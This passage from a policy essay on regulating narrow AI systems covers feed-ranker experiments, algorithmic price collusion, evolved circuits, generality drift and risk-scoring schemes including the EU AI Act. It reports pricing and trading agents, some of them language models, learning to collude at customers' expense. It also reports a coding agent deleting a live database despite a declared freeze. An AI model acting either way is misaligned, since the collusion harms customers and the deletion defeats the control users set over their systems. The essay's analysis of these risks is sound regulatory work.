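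People who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey also came only a day after the experiment ended.

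In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a platform won't necessarily lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

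*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most surprising result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among the roughly one quarter who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect. Neither switch affected affective polarization or well-being.

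Gauthier and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists. People began to follow some of these activists and then kept seeing their posts in any feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure. The result matters for containment because it suggests that turning off a ranker may not undo its effects, although a shift toward one side's opinions isn't in itself a harm.

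### One person's feed and everyone's feed

These studies disagree partly because their results are described only as "an effect" or "no effect". Seven of the eight attitude estimates by Nyhan and colleagues were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Stray and colleagues found a reduction of about the same size, yet the two experiments were reported as opposite findings.

The studies also tested different things. Hostility toward the other party changes slowly, while opinions on a current war or criminal investigation may change within weeks. Removing the most hostile posts tests more directly whether such posts cause hostility than sorting all posts by time does. Adding a ranker may also have a larger effect than removing one.

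Nearly all of these experiments changed the feeds of individual participants and left everyone else's alone. As *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Politicians and journalists also keep writing for the ranked feed. The experiments therefore tend to underestimate the effect of changing a platform's ranking for everyone.

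Suppose a ranker raises a person's hostility by 0.02 SD through that person's own feed and by another 0.08 SD through the behavior of friends who use it. An experiment that randomizes individuals would measure only the 0.02, but switching off the ranker for everyone would remove 0.10. To measure the larger figure, researchers have to assign whole communities to one feed or the other. This requires more people, because members of a community resemble each other and each adds less information. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01 between members, researchers need about 11 times as many people (1 + 999 × 0.01), or roughly 17,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. A large platform could easily manage that. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that LinkedIn already groups connected users this way to learn how a change to readers'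 feeds affects the people who write posts.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, estimates that the total effect on society could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments measured. His reason is that the experiments were short and had limited reach. If they missed an effect of 0.03 standard deviations (SD), the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, so social media could account for a quarter to a half of that growth.

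Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before these platforms existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan anger, and other countries with the same platforms did not have a similar rise. These objections seem stronger than the scaling argument, which shows only that the experiments do not rule out a large effect.

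### Teenagers' mental health

There is a similar dispute over mental health. Since 2012, US teenagers have reported more depression and distress, and their rates of suicide and self-harm have risen (Felton 2026, *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*). The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for much of this. Others, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, think the evidence points to other causes.

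Skeptics of these harms have a strong case. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That is a correlation of only about 0.06, and part of it may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. When researchers randomly assign people to quit social media, mental health usually improves only a little. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations among adults who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Teenage suicide also began to rise around 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones, and economic hardship may have contributed.

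The ranking experiments also support the skeptics, since neither the seven-week nor the six-month study found any effect on well-being. If an algorithm seriously harmed the average user's mood, we would expect replacing it for six months to have at least a small effect.

Felton answers that these trials test the wrong thing, for three reasons:

- **Quitting differs from joining.** A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit after she closes her account.
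- **Weeks differ from years.** Most trials last one to three weeks, while the theory concerns a whole adolescence.
- **One person differs from a generation.** A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online. If all of them quit, they might see each other more.

The third point matters most because it means that quitting alone could be bad for each teenager even if all of them would be better off without social media. Felton concludes only that small effects in these trials are weak evidence against social media having caused the decline, not that it did cause it.

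One natural experiment comes closer to the right test, because Facebook spread from college to college between 2004 and 2006 and gave whole student bodies access at once. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that got it earlier and later, and reported in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is somewhat larger than most estimates from studies of people quitting. The early site was much less absorbing than a modern phone app, but it also had no ranked feed for almost all of that period, so the harm probably came from social comparison among students and not from a recommender. The evidence that social media does some harm on average is therefore better than the evidence that ranking algorithms do.

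### The 2026 verdicts on addictive design

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in a related case in New Mexico (*'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, Common Dreams, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (*Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 1290 WJNO, 2026).

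The verdict is compatible with a tiny average effect. If a product harms one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and leaves the other 99 unaffected, the average harm is 0.01 SD. An experiment could easily miss an effect that small, while a jury that hears one person's history in detail might see the harm clearly. But the jury decides whether the company's design harmed that person, so its verdict doesn't show how many others were harmed in the same way.

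Lawsuits can work when harm falls heavily on a few people, because those people have a reason to sue and damage they can prove. If the feed instead makes every user worse off by 0.01 standard deviations, no individual could show a court any damage, so liability would not stop the company, however large the total harm.

### A ceiling for totals

The definition of the consequence ceiling can cover recommender systems, since it counts all losses until someone outside stops the system. For a trading bot that may take minutes. For a feed it may take a decade, because people first have to discover that there is anything to stop. The total harm is then roughly:

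H = N × h × T

Here N is the number of users, h the average harm to each user per year, and T the number of years until someone detects the harm and ends it. If a ranker leads a billion people to waste one minute a day, the loss is about 6 billion hours a year. A ceiling on the loss would use the largest h that any permitted ranking could cause, which may be well above the harm from the current one. Piccardi and colleagues showed, by promoting hostile posts for a week, that the same controls can push people's feelings either way.

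Total harm can be a misleading measure, because many people would deny that a billion wasted minutes are as bad as a blackout that kills someone, even if the totals were equal. A regulator would therefore also need to know how the harm is distributed, especially how many people it pushes into serious illness.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already regulates platforms partly by how many people they reach. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to society every year, including risks to mental well-being, and must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. By contrast, Aguirre's safe harbor could cover a feed ranker of any reach, since the ranker is narrow and may need little computation to train. The Act's risk assessments seem more useful than its alternative feed, given how little the chronological feeds changed people's attitudes.

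Platforms could measure h directly by keeping some users on a simpler feed for years and surveying them alongside other users. A group of 157,000 is less than 0.02 percent of a billion users. Some groups should be whole communities, so that the comparison includes the effects people have on each other. The groups should also include new users from the day they join, because people who have already used a ranked feed may keep following the accounts it showed them. Outside researchers would need access to the results, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its most profitable ranking does harm.

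## Whether superhuman skill widens what a narrow system can do

A better feed ranker chooses from the same posts as a worse one and shows them on the same screens, but it may find an order of posts that no earlier ranker tried. To judge whether this makes it more dangerous, it helps to keep three things apart:

- The *nominal action space* is the set of outputs a designer says the system can produce. For a voltage controller, these are settings between two limits.
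- The *effective action space* is the set of outcomes the system can bring about through those outputs, including ones the designer never considered. For the controller, it may include a blackout in the next country.
- The outcomes *a given policy finds* are the part of the effective action space that the system actually reaches, as currently trained.

The case for taking skill seriously then goes as follows:

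1. The outputs and the surroundings together fix the effective action space. A smarter program with the same outputs in the same place has the same one.
2. The consequence ceiling covers every permitted policy, so it doesn't rise with skill either.
3. People and older programs have tried only some sequences of outputs, so their records cover only part of the space.
4. A stronger optimizer searches more of the space and keeps whatever scores well, which may include outcomes that nobody has seen.
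5. The worst loss on record is therefore only a lower bound on the ceiling. The gap can start to matter when a stronger program takes over, even if its outputs are exactly the same.

The fourth step depends on how outcomes are scored. An optimizer searches for outcomes that score well, and these need not be harmful. If harmful outcomes score badly, a more skilled system will usually be safer.

### A controller with 64 possible runs

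An invented controller is small enough to check completely. Once a second, for six seconds, it nudges the voltage up or down by one unit. The surrounding grid keeps any swing going, so that it reverses direction every second without shrinking:

new swing = nudge − previous swing

The controller has only two outputs, which give 2⁶ = 64 possible runs:

| Size of final swing | Number of runs | Example |
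| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | up, up, up, up, up, up |
| 2 | 30 | up, up, up, up, up, down |
| 4 | 12 | up, down, up, down, up, up |
| 6 | 2 | up, down, up, down, up, down |

Suppose human operators ran this equipment for years and never reversed direction more than once in six seconds. They would have used 12 of the 64 runs, none of which produces a swing above 2. If the equipment burns out at a swing of 5, their records would show no damage and no sign that damage was possible.

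Random testing would find one of the two worst runs about once in 32 tries. If each run lasted 60 seconds, the chance of a random run alternating perfectly would be about 1 in 600 million billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss such a run, but an optimizer could find it just by learning to reverse once a second.

The controller would learn this if its owner also had a battery that earned money by damping voltage swings, and trained the controller to maximize revenue. If the owner trained it to keep the voltage steady, the same optimizer would learn to always nudge in one direction, which keeps the swing at 1 or less.

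### Evolved circuits

Some early evidence that optimizers find such outcomes comes from electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, a program that tests a population of designs, keeps the best and varies them at random. The algorithm could set 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, which many people thought was impossible with cells that reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals.

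The circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 generations. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but holding them at a constant value still made the circuit worse. Thompson suggests that they acted on their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors outside it.

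*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. But the score also rewarded any strong output signal, and some circuits scored well without oscillating. They had become radios that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, or stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

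In both experiments, the nominal action space was a list of switch settings, but the effective action space included whatever the wiring, the air and the other equipment in the room allowed. Neither algorithm was intelligent in any ordinary sense, but a score, real hardware and many attempts were enough for each to find solutions that an expert would not have listed.

The experimenters had deliberately dropped the usual rules of circuit design, which exist partly to prevent such side effects. A company that kept those rules would probably see fewer surprises. The circuits harmed nobody, so they show only that a designer's list of possible outcomes can be badly incomplete.

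### Pricing programs

Pricing programs have a very simple output, a number, and many companies already use them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which such programs set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. In the basic version, two firms each choose from 15 prices, and each program remembers both firms' last prices. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. After every period, the program updates one entry:

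new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning speed and δ is the weight on future profit. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an entry of 6.0 rises to about 6.03 if its price earns a profit of 0.30 and leads to a situation worth 6.2. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest values.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (ordinary competition) to 100 percent (the two firms acting as a monopoly). The programs reached between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the settings. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

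To see what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. Calvano and colleagues interpret the other program's response as punishment, which fits how economists define collusion, where each firm keeps its price high because it would lose by undercutting. Programs without memory, which can't punish, set nearly competitive prices.

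These programs weren't superhuman in general, but they may have been better than people at unspoken collusion. They still reached 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Early laboratory experiments with human sellers rarely found such collusion among three firms and almost never among four, although some later ones did. A regulator who relied on the early experiments would have expected little harm from pricing software in a market with four sellers.

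The harm is also diffuse, and it is hard to address under competition law because the law mainly targets agreements between competitors, and there was no agreement between these programs.

### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. About 30 percent of stations changed their pricing in several ways within four weeks, most of them in mid-2017.

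Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from the rest, for example because their managers expect margins to rise. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted which stations adopted it from decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station. Margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose only at stations with competitors. Their 2020 working paper reported that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose 28 percent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, that would add about €1.10 to a 50-liter tank.

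The pattern of results, more than the average, suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors and any station that adopted it alone, but it helped neither.

The study still has real gaps because the researchers inferred adoption instead of observing it. They also couldn't see what the software did, so simple rules might have produced the same result as learning. A headquarters may also introduce other changes along with new software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* estimates that the German programs took a couple of years to reach collusive prices, about as long as human sellers take. That fits gradual learning, but something else could also have raised margins in that time.

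### Objections to the simulations

One practical objection is that Q-learning is too slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if a shop changes its prices hourly, or about 590 days if it changes them every minute. However, prices began to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much sooner in some runs.

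A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found high prices, as Calvano and colleagues had. Then they stopped the learning and matched each program with one from a different pair. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so almost none of the coordination learned with one partner carried over to another.

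The same experiment casts doubt on the punishment explanation. When one program was forced to *raise* its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its price, just as it did after a price cut. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same level or cycle from every starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best way to undercut each program. Cutting to the best short-run price for one period usually lost money, as in the original study, but the best plan raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. Prices stayed high because neither program had tried that plan. Calvano and colleagues had found much less room for improvement, with both programs playing a best response in about half of the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, but they used a different training procedure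 and another measure of the gain.

Other researchers attribute high prices to statistical mistakes. A program that ignores its rival may underestimate how many customers a higher price would lose, and so charge too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple programs, which estimate demand and then pick the best price, can overcharge in this way without threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which prices were competitive when programs learned what every price would have earned, and high when they learned only from the price they had charged.

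These objections matter more to a court deciding whether firms colluded than to customers, who pay the same high price either way. They also make the effect of greater skill harder to predict. If prices are high because two programs overlook a profitable price cut, a smarter program might find it and bring prices down. Two smarter programs might instead learn to punish each other's price cuts effectively, which would keep prices high. The simulations support the claim that a program can reach outcomes its designer never intended, but they don't show that more skill always makes those outcomes worse.

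*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of this work also covers markets with only two sellers. Collusion is usually harder with more sellers. The German result is stronger evidence of actual harm, while the simulations better show how it could happen.

### Trading agents and language models

Similar results have appeared in simulated financial markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which trading programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade on that information less aggressively than competition would require. Prices then adjusted more slowly, and the programs together made more money at other traders' expense.

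The trading programs colluded in two ways. One was the threat of punishment, which worked only when prices weren't too efficient and the programs' information advantage wasn't too large. The other was a shared bias in how they learned, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity". This bias sustained collusion even in efficient markets, and it resembles the common-mode failures of identical software.

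Several trading bots that each stay within their limits could still make prices less accurate for everyone. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) warns that collusion could also set off failures in linked markets. Its main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, but regulators traced the crash to programs reacting to trading volume, so the link to collusion is speculative.

Language models have also set high prices in simulations. They aren't narrow systems, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that a company can use them without long training in its own market.

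### Domains that stay closed

The opposing view is that skill hardly matters if the domain is closed. A Go program can only place stones or pass, however strong it is, and KataGo's worst failures only lost it some games. In a formal domain with such limited output, even the worst outcome is mild, so better search can't lead to a disaster.

I find this convincing for Go, but it depends on three conditions that many narrow systems don't meet.

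First, the program has to learn in a complete simulator. The rules of Go fit into a short program, and training within them can't reward the use of anything else, such as electrical noise in the laptop. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced their radio, because a simulation includes only the interactions its programmer put in. A voltage controller trained in a grid simulator wouldn't learn to exploit relays that the simulator left out, but its engineers also couldn't use the simulator to see what its commands would do to those relays.

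Second, the program must not learn from its effects on the world. Pricing programs learn from real sales, and feed rankers learn from real clicks, so they can discover how people respond even if no designer considered how people would respond. Freezing a program after training prevents this learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave their pricing programs new partners but let them keep learning, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered.

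The third condition is that nobody acts on the output in a way that matters outside the domain. Even Go doesn't quite meet this condition, although the people who learned from AlphaGo's output changed only how they play the game. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, as saying that the move is now part of Go knowledge. Top players also study opening patterns that a later version discovered.

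Readers can do much more with other outputs. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company reported that they had reversed the score of a program that designs molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers made none of the molecules. The program could only output chemical structures, so the danger depended on whether someone had the skill and intention to make one.

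The voltage controller fails the first condition, and fails the second if it keeps learning on the live grid. Its outputs move equipment directly, so they don't need a reader to have an effect. Limits on the controller's total output would help at any skill level, because they shrink the effective action space.

### Drift toward generality

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a narrow system stays narrow as it improves. Aguirre warns in a footnote that greatly increasing a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. If so, a regulator couldn't treat narrowness as a fixed property of a product.

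Aguirre's main example doesn't quite support this, because the system in it is already general and capable, and people could easily make it autonomous. According to a second footnote, which is more relevant, driving looks like a narrow task, and relatively small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but making it safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the world.

Rare situations matter when the standard is high. Roughly one person dies on US roads for every 80 million miles driven. A situation that comes up once in a million miles, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, comes up 80 times in that distance. If a self-driving car killed someone one time in ten, that situation alone would cause eight deaths over the same distance in which human drivers have one from all causes. Engineers can't write a rule for every such case, so the car needs some general understanding of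 people and objects.

Superhuman skill doesn't always widen what a narrow system can do. KataGo and AlphaFold both became superhuman without learning anything outside their fields. The effect seems to depend on how open the domain is, which would make it weak for board games, stronger for warehouses and very strong for public roads.

Companies may also start from a general model because it is cheaper. Aguirre expects developers with a fixed computing budget to use perhaps half of it for general training and the rest for a narrower range of tasks. Waymo published research in 2024 on a driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

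A driving system with broad knowledge still has only the steering, brakes and accelerator, so the knowledge doesn't enlarge its effective action space. But the same model could do much more if someone connected it to other outputs, whereas a Go program would be useless in a car. This is a problem for Aguirre's safe harbor for narrow systems, which requires a limited scope that the developers specifically trained for. Applied strictly, the safe harbor could cover a car that can't understand a police officer's hand signals and exclude one that can.

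## Scoring domains on all the criteria together

A safe harbor based on the harm a failure could cause would not penalize the more capable car, but its drafters would have to combine criteria that often rank systems differently. For example, an air-defense system can kill hundreds of people with one shot, though on most days it does nothing. A feed ranker does almost no damage at any one moment but may do a great deal over ten years.

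The table below scores six deployments from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). The Go program runs on people's laptops. The router directs robots in several warehouses, the controller adjusts equipment at 1,000 substations, and the payment program sends a large bank's instant payments to any account. The air-defense system fires automatically near a civilian air route, and the feed ranker has a billion users.

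| | Go program | Warehouse router | Voltage controller | Payment release | Air defense | Feed ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ceiling, one incident** | 1: a lost game | 2: the building | 3: regional blackout | 2: much of the bank's cash | 3: a full airliner | 1: one upsetting post |
| **Coupling** | 1: stands alone | 2: tight inside, loose outside | 3: faults spread in seconds | 2: others await the money | 2: radars share tracks | 1: plenty of slack |
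| **Authority** | 1: draws a board | 2: moves robots indoors | 3: moves equipment unasked | 3: sends money unasked | 3: fires unasked | 2: picks what people see |
| **Time to harm** (3 = short) | 1: nothing to prevent | 2: minutes before a fire takes hold | 3: seconds | 3: ten seconds | 3: about a minute | 1: months or years |
| **Reversibility** (3 = hard to undo) | 1: start a new game | 2: rebuild, at a cost | 2: power back in a day | 3: recipient must agree | 3: deaths | 2: some effects persist |
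| **Replication** | 3: identical copies everywhere | 2: several warehouses | 3: 1,000 substations | 2: one bank, many customers | 2: several batteries | 3: everyone at once |
| **Accumulation** | 1: nothing to add up | 1: small delays | 2: slightly higher bills | 2: small errors, many customers | 1: rarely fires | 3: a billion users |

Superhuman skill has no row because it doesn't raise the ceiling.

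### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst score

Suppose a regulator gives lighter treatment to any system that scores better than one with a 2 in each of the seven rows. If the regulator adds the scores, the system needs a total below 14. If it multiplies them, the system needs a product below 2⁷ = 128. If it uses only the worst score, a single 3 is enough for strict treatment.

| | Sum | Product | Worst score |
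| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go program | 9 (light) | 3 (light) | 3 (strict) |
| Warehouse router | 13 (light) | 64 (light) | 2 (light) |
| Voltage controller | 19 (strict) | 972 (strict) | 3 (strict) |
| Payment release | 17 (strict) | 432 (strict) | 3 (strict) |
| Air defense | 17 (strict) | 324 (strict) | 3 (strict) |
| Feed ranker | 13 (light) | 36 (light) | 3 (strict) |

The feed ranker gets light treatment whether its scores are added or multiplied. It scores 3 only on replication and accumulation, and its low scores on the other criteria offset those 3s without reducing the total harm. Aguirre's tiers have the same weakness, since counting strong properties amounts to adding three yes-or-no scores.

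Adding the scores also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. For worst-case loss, the first step goes from a lost game to a burnt warehouse, and the second goes from a burnt warehouse to a regional blackout.

Multiplying the scores makes the payment program look more dangerous than the air-defense system, only because the air-defense system rarely fires and so gets a 1 for accumulation. Car makers had a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers rated each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. A fault that could kill someone but was rare and easy to detect might get 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance got 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 2019 the American and German car industry groups replaced the multiplication with a table that puts severity first.

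The worst-score rule puts the feed ranker in the strict class, but it also puts the Go program there, because every copy of a program like KataGo has the same weakness. Lowering the Go program's replication score because the copies are harmless would mean scoring the ceiling a second time instead of scoring replication.

A worst-score rule also gets stricter with each criterion a regulator adds. If a rater has a 10 percent chance of wrongly giving a 3 in any one row, a harmless system has a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of wrongly getting at least one in seven rows.

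### Asking the questions in order

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by asking about the criteria in sequence and stopping once the answer is clear:

1. **Can the system do much harm at all?** If its ceiling and accumulation scores are both 1, light rules apply, whatever its other scores. The Go program stops here.
2. **Does small harm add up?** If accumulation is 3, strict rules apply, including a duty to measure the total harm. The feed ranker stops here.
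3. **Could people step in?** Unless authority and time to harm are both 3, ordinary rules apply. The warehouse router stops here.
4. **Would the damage be very large, spread or be hard to undo?** If ceiling, coupling, reversibility or replication is 3, strict rules apply. Otherwise ordinary rules do. The voltage controller, the payment program and the air-defense system all end up in the strict class.

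These results seem more sensible than those of the other three rules, but they depend heavily on how the questions are written. If the first question covered only the ceiling, the feed ranker would be sorted at that question, along with the Go program.

The third question has a serious gap, because the Post Office's Horizon system would score 1 for authority and get ordinary rules even though convictions relied on its figures. To close the gap, a regulator could score the authority of everyone who acts on the output without checking it independently. Horizon would then score 3 for authority, but it would still pass the test for time to harm because the prosecutions took months. The regulator would also have to ask whether the people with time to intervene had the information they needed.

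### Two schemes from 2026

Ghanem uses ordered conditions much like these to decide how much a machine may do by itself in software security. The criteria are consequence, reversibility, time, verifiability (whether an independent check exists) and adversarial exposure (whether an attacker can influence the inputs). They apply to each action separately:

| Machine's role | When Ghanem allows it |
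| --- | --- |
| Acts alone | Undoing the action is automatic and fast, little harm is possible, a good independent check exists and attackers have little influence |
| Acts within limits that a person set in advance | The action is too fast for human review, but people can undo it or check it independently |
| Acts after a person approves | The harm could be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
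| Only advises | No good independent check exists, and either the harm could be serious or attackers have influence |

A person always has to decide on some matters, such as changing the limits or retraining a model.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes, but the data could be recovered from a stored snapshot. The company then separated test data from live data and improved its tools for undoing changes.

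This scheme stops being useful for the air-defense system. A mistaken shot is irreversible, and there may be no independent check, as with the Patriot's false missile track. Under the scheme, the machine could then only advise, but a crew with less than a minute to decide may not be able to use the advice. Ghanem wrote the scheme for software and acknowledges that consequence would need to be treated separately for systems with physical effects, which people often can't undo.

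In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a second scheme, with three tiers of access to language models and the agents built on them. Anyone could use systems in the lowest tier anonymously, while the top tier would be open only to vetted organizations, with every use recorded. Four axes determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, how consequential its domain is, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. A system goes in the highest tier that any axis indicates, so this is a worst-score rule.

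The scheme's list of high-consequence domains includes infrastructure control, defense, aviation, financial markets and "mass communication at scale". If the scheme covered narrow systems, the feed ranker would therefore go in the top tier even if it took very little computation to train. But the warehouse router might also go there, because the autonomy axis raises the rating of any system that runs for long periods with authority over external actions.

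Restricting access makes sense for a program that designs toxic molecules, where the main danger is that the wrong person gets it. It does much less for a voltage controller, because a vetted grid operator would qualify for access and its controller could still black out a region by mistake.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act defines four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses it barely regulates. High-risk uses include exam scoring, sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. Companies that sell such systems will have to meet requirements including risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

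These requirements do not apply yet. They had a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it:

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses on the Act's own list, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

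Lawmakers postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Older systems get a further exemption. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. It could supply one voltage controller in November 2027 and 999 more after the deadline. This is convenient for industry but does not address the risk of deploying many copies of the same system. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

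The Act uses some of the criteria in the table to update the list, not to score each system. According to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, before changing the list the Commission must consider whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome, and harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible. The Commission can add uses only in areas already on the list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* shows, so covering a new kind of danger elsewhere would require new legislation.

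### Why scores change

Two careful people can score the same system differently. The feed ranker gets a 1 for time to harm because its harm builds up over years, but people may also need years to detect that harm. Ghanem compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs, and on that basis a rater might well give the feed ranker a 3. That would raise its sum to 15, which means strict treatment, and its product to 108, which still means light treatment. Raters can also disagree about coupling, since Perrow gave no units for it.

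A score also applies to a particular deployment more than to a field, so a regulator who gave all of finance one score would be wrong about most financial systems. The payment program, for example, would score much better if it paid only a company's own subsidiaries. In Ghanem's scheme, a program that attacks software to find its flaws may act within preset limits against an isolated copy, but needs a person's approval for each attack on a live system.

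Connecting systems can change their scores without any change to the software. Suppose 500 warehouses each use 2 megawatts (MW) to charge their robots, and their owners connect the routers to electricity prices. When the price drops, all 500 routers start charging at once, and demand jumps by 1,000 MW. Spain's grid lost about that much generation in one of the last steps before it collapsed. The routers still only move and charge robots, but their coupling score should now be 3, and perhaps their ceiling score should be too. A regulator who scored them before the connection would have to notice the change and score them again.

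Operators can also describe a system to suit the rule. The EU Act treats a grid controller as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under the 2026 amendment, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and systems intended solely to optimize performance have no safety function. A company could therefore describe a voltage controller as preventing damage from high voltage or as reducing energy losses. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which should include the controller under either description, but the Commission's draft guidance interprets this part of the definition narrowly.

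The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance show how much can depend on wording:

- A system that detects anomalies in grid data, to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, is high-risk.
- A system that detects anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them is not.
- A system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the guidance accepts that a malfunction "can affect grid stability". The Commission considers the link to harm too indirect.

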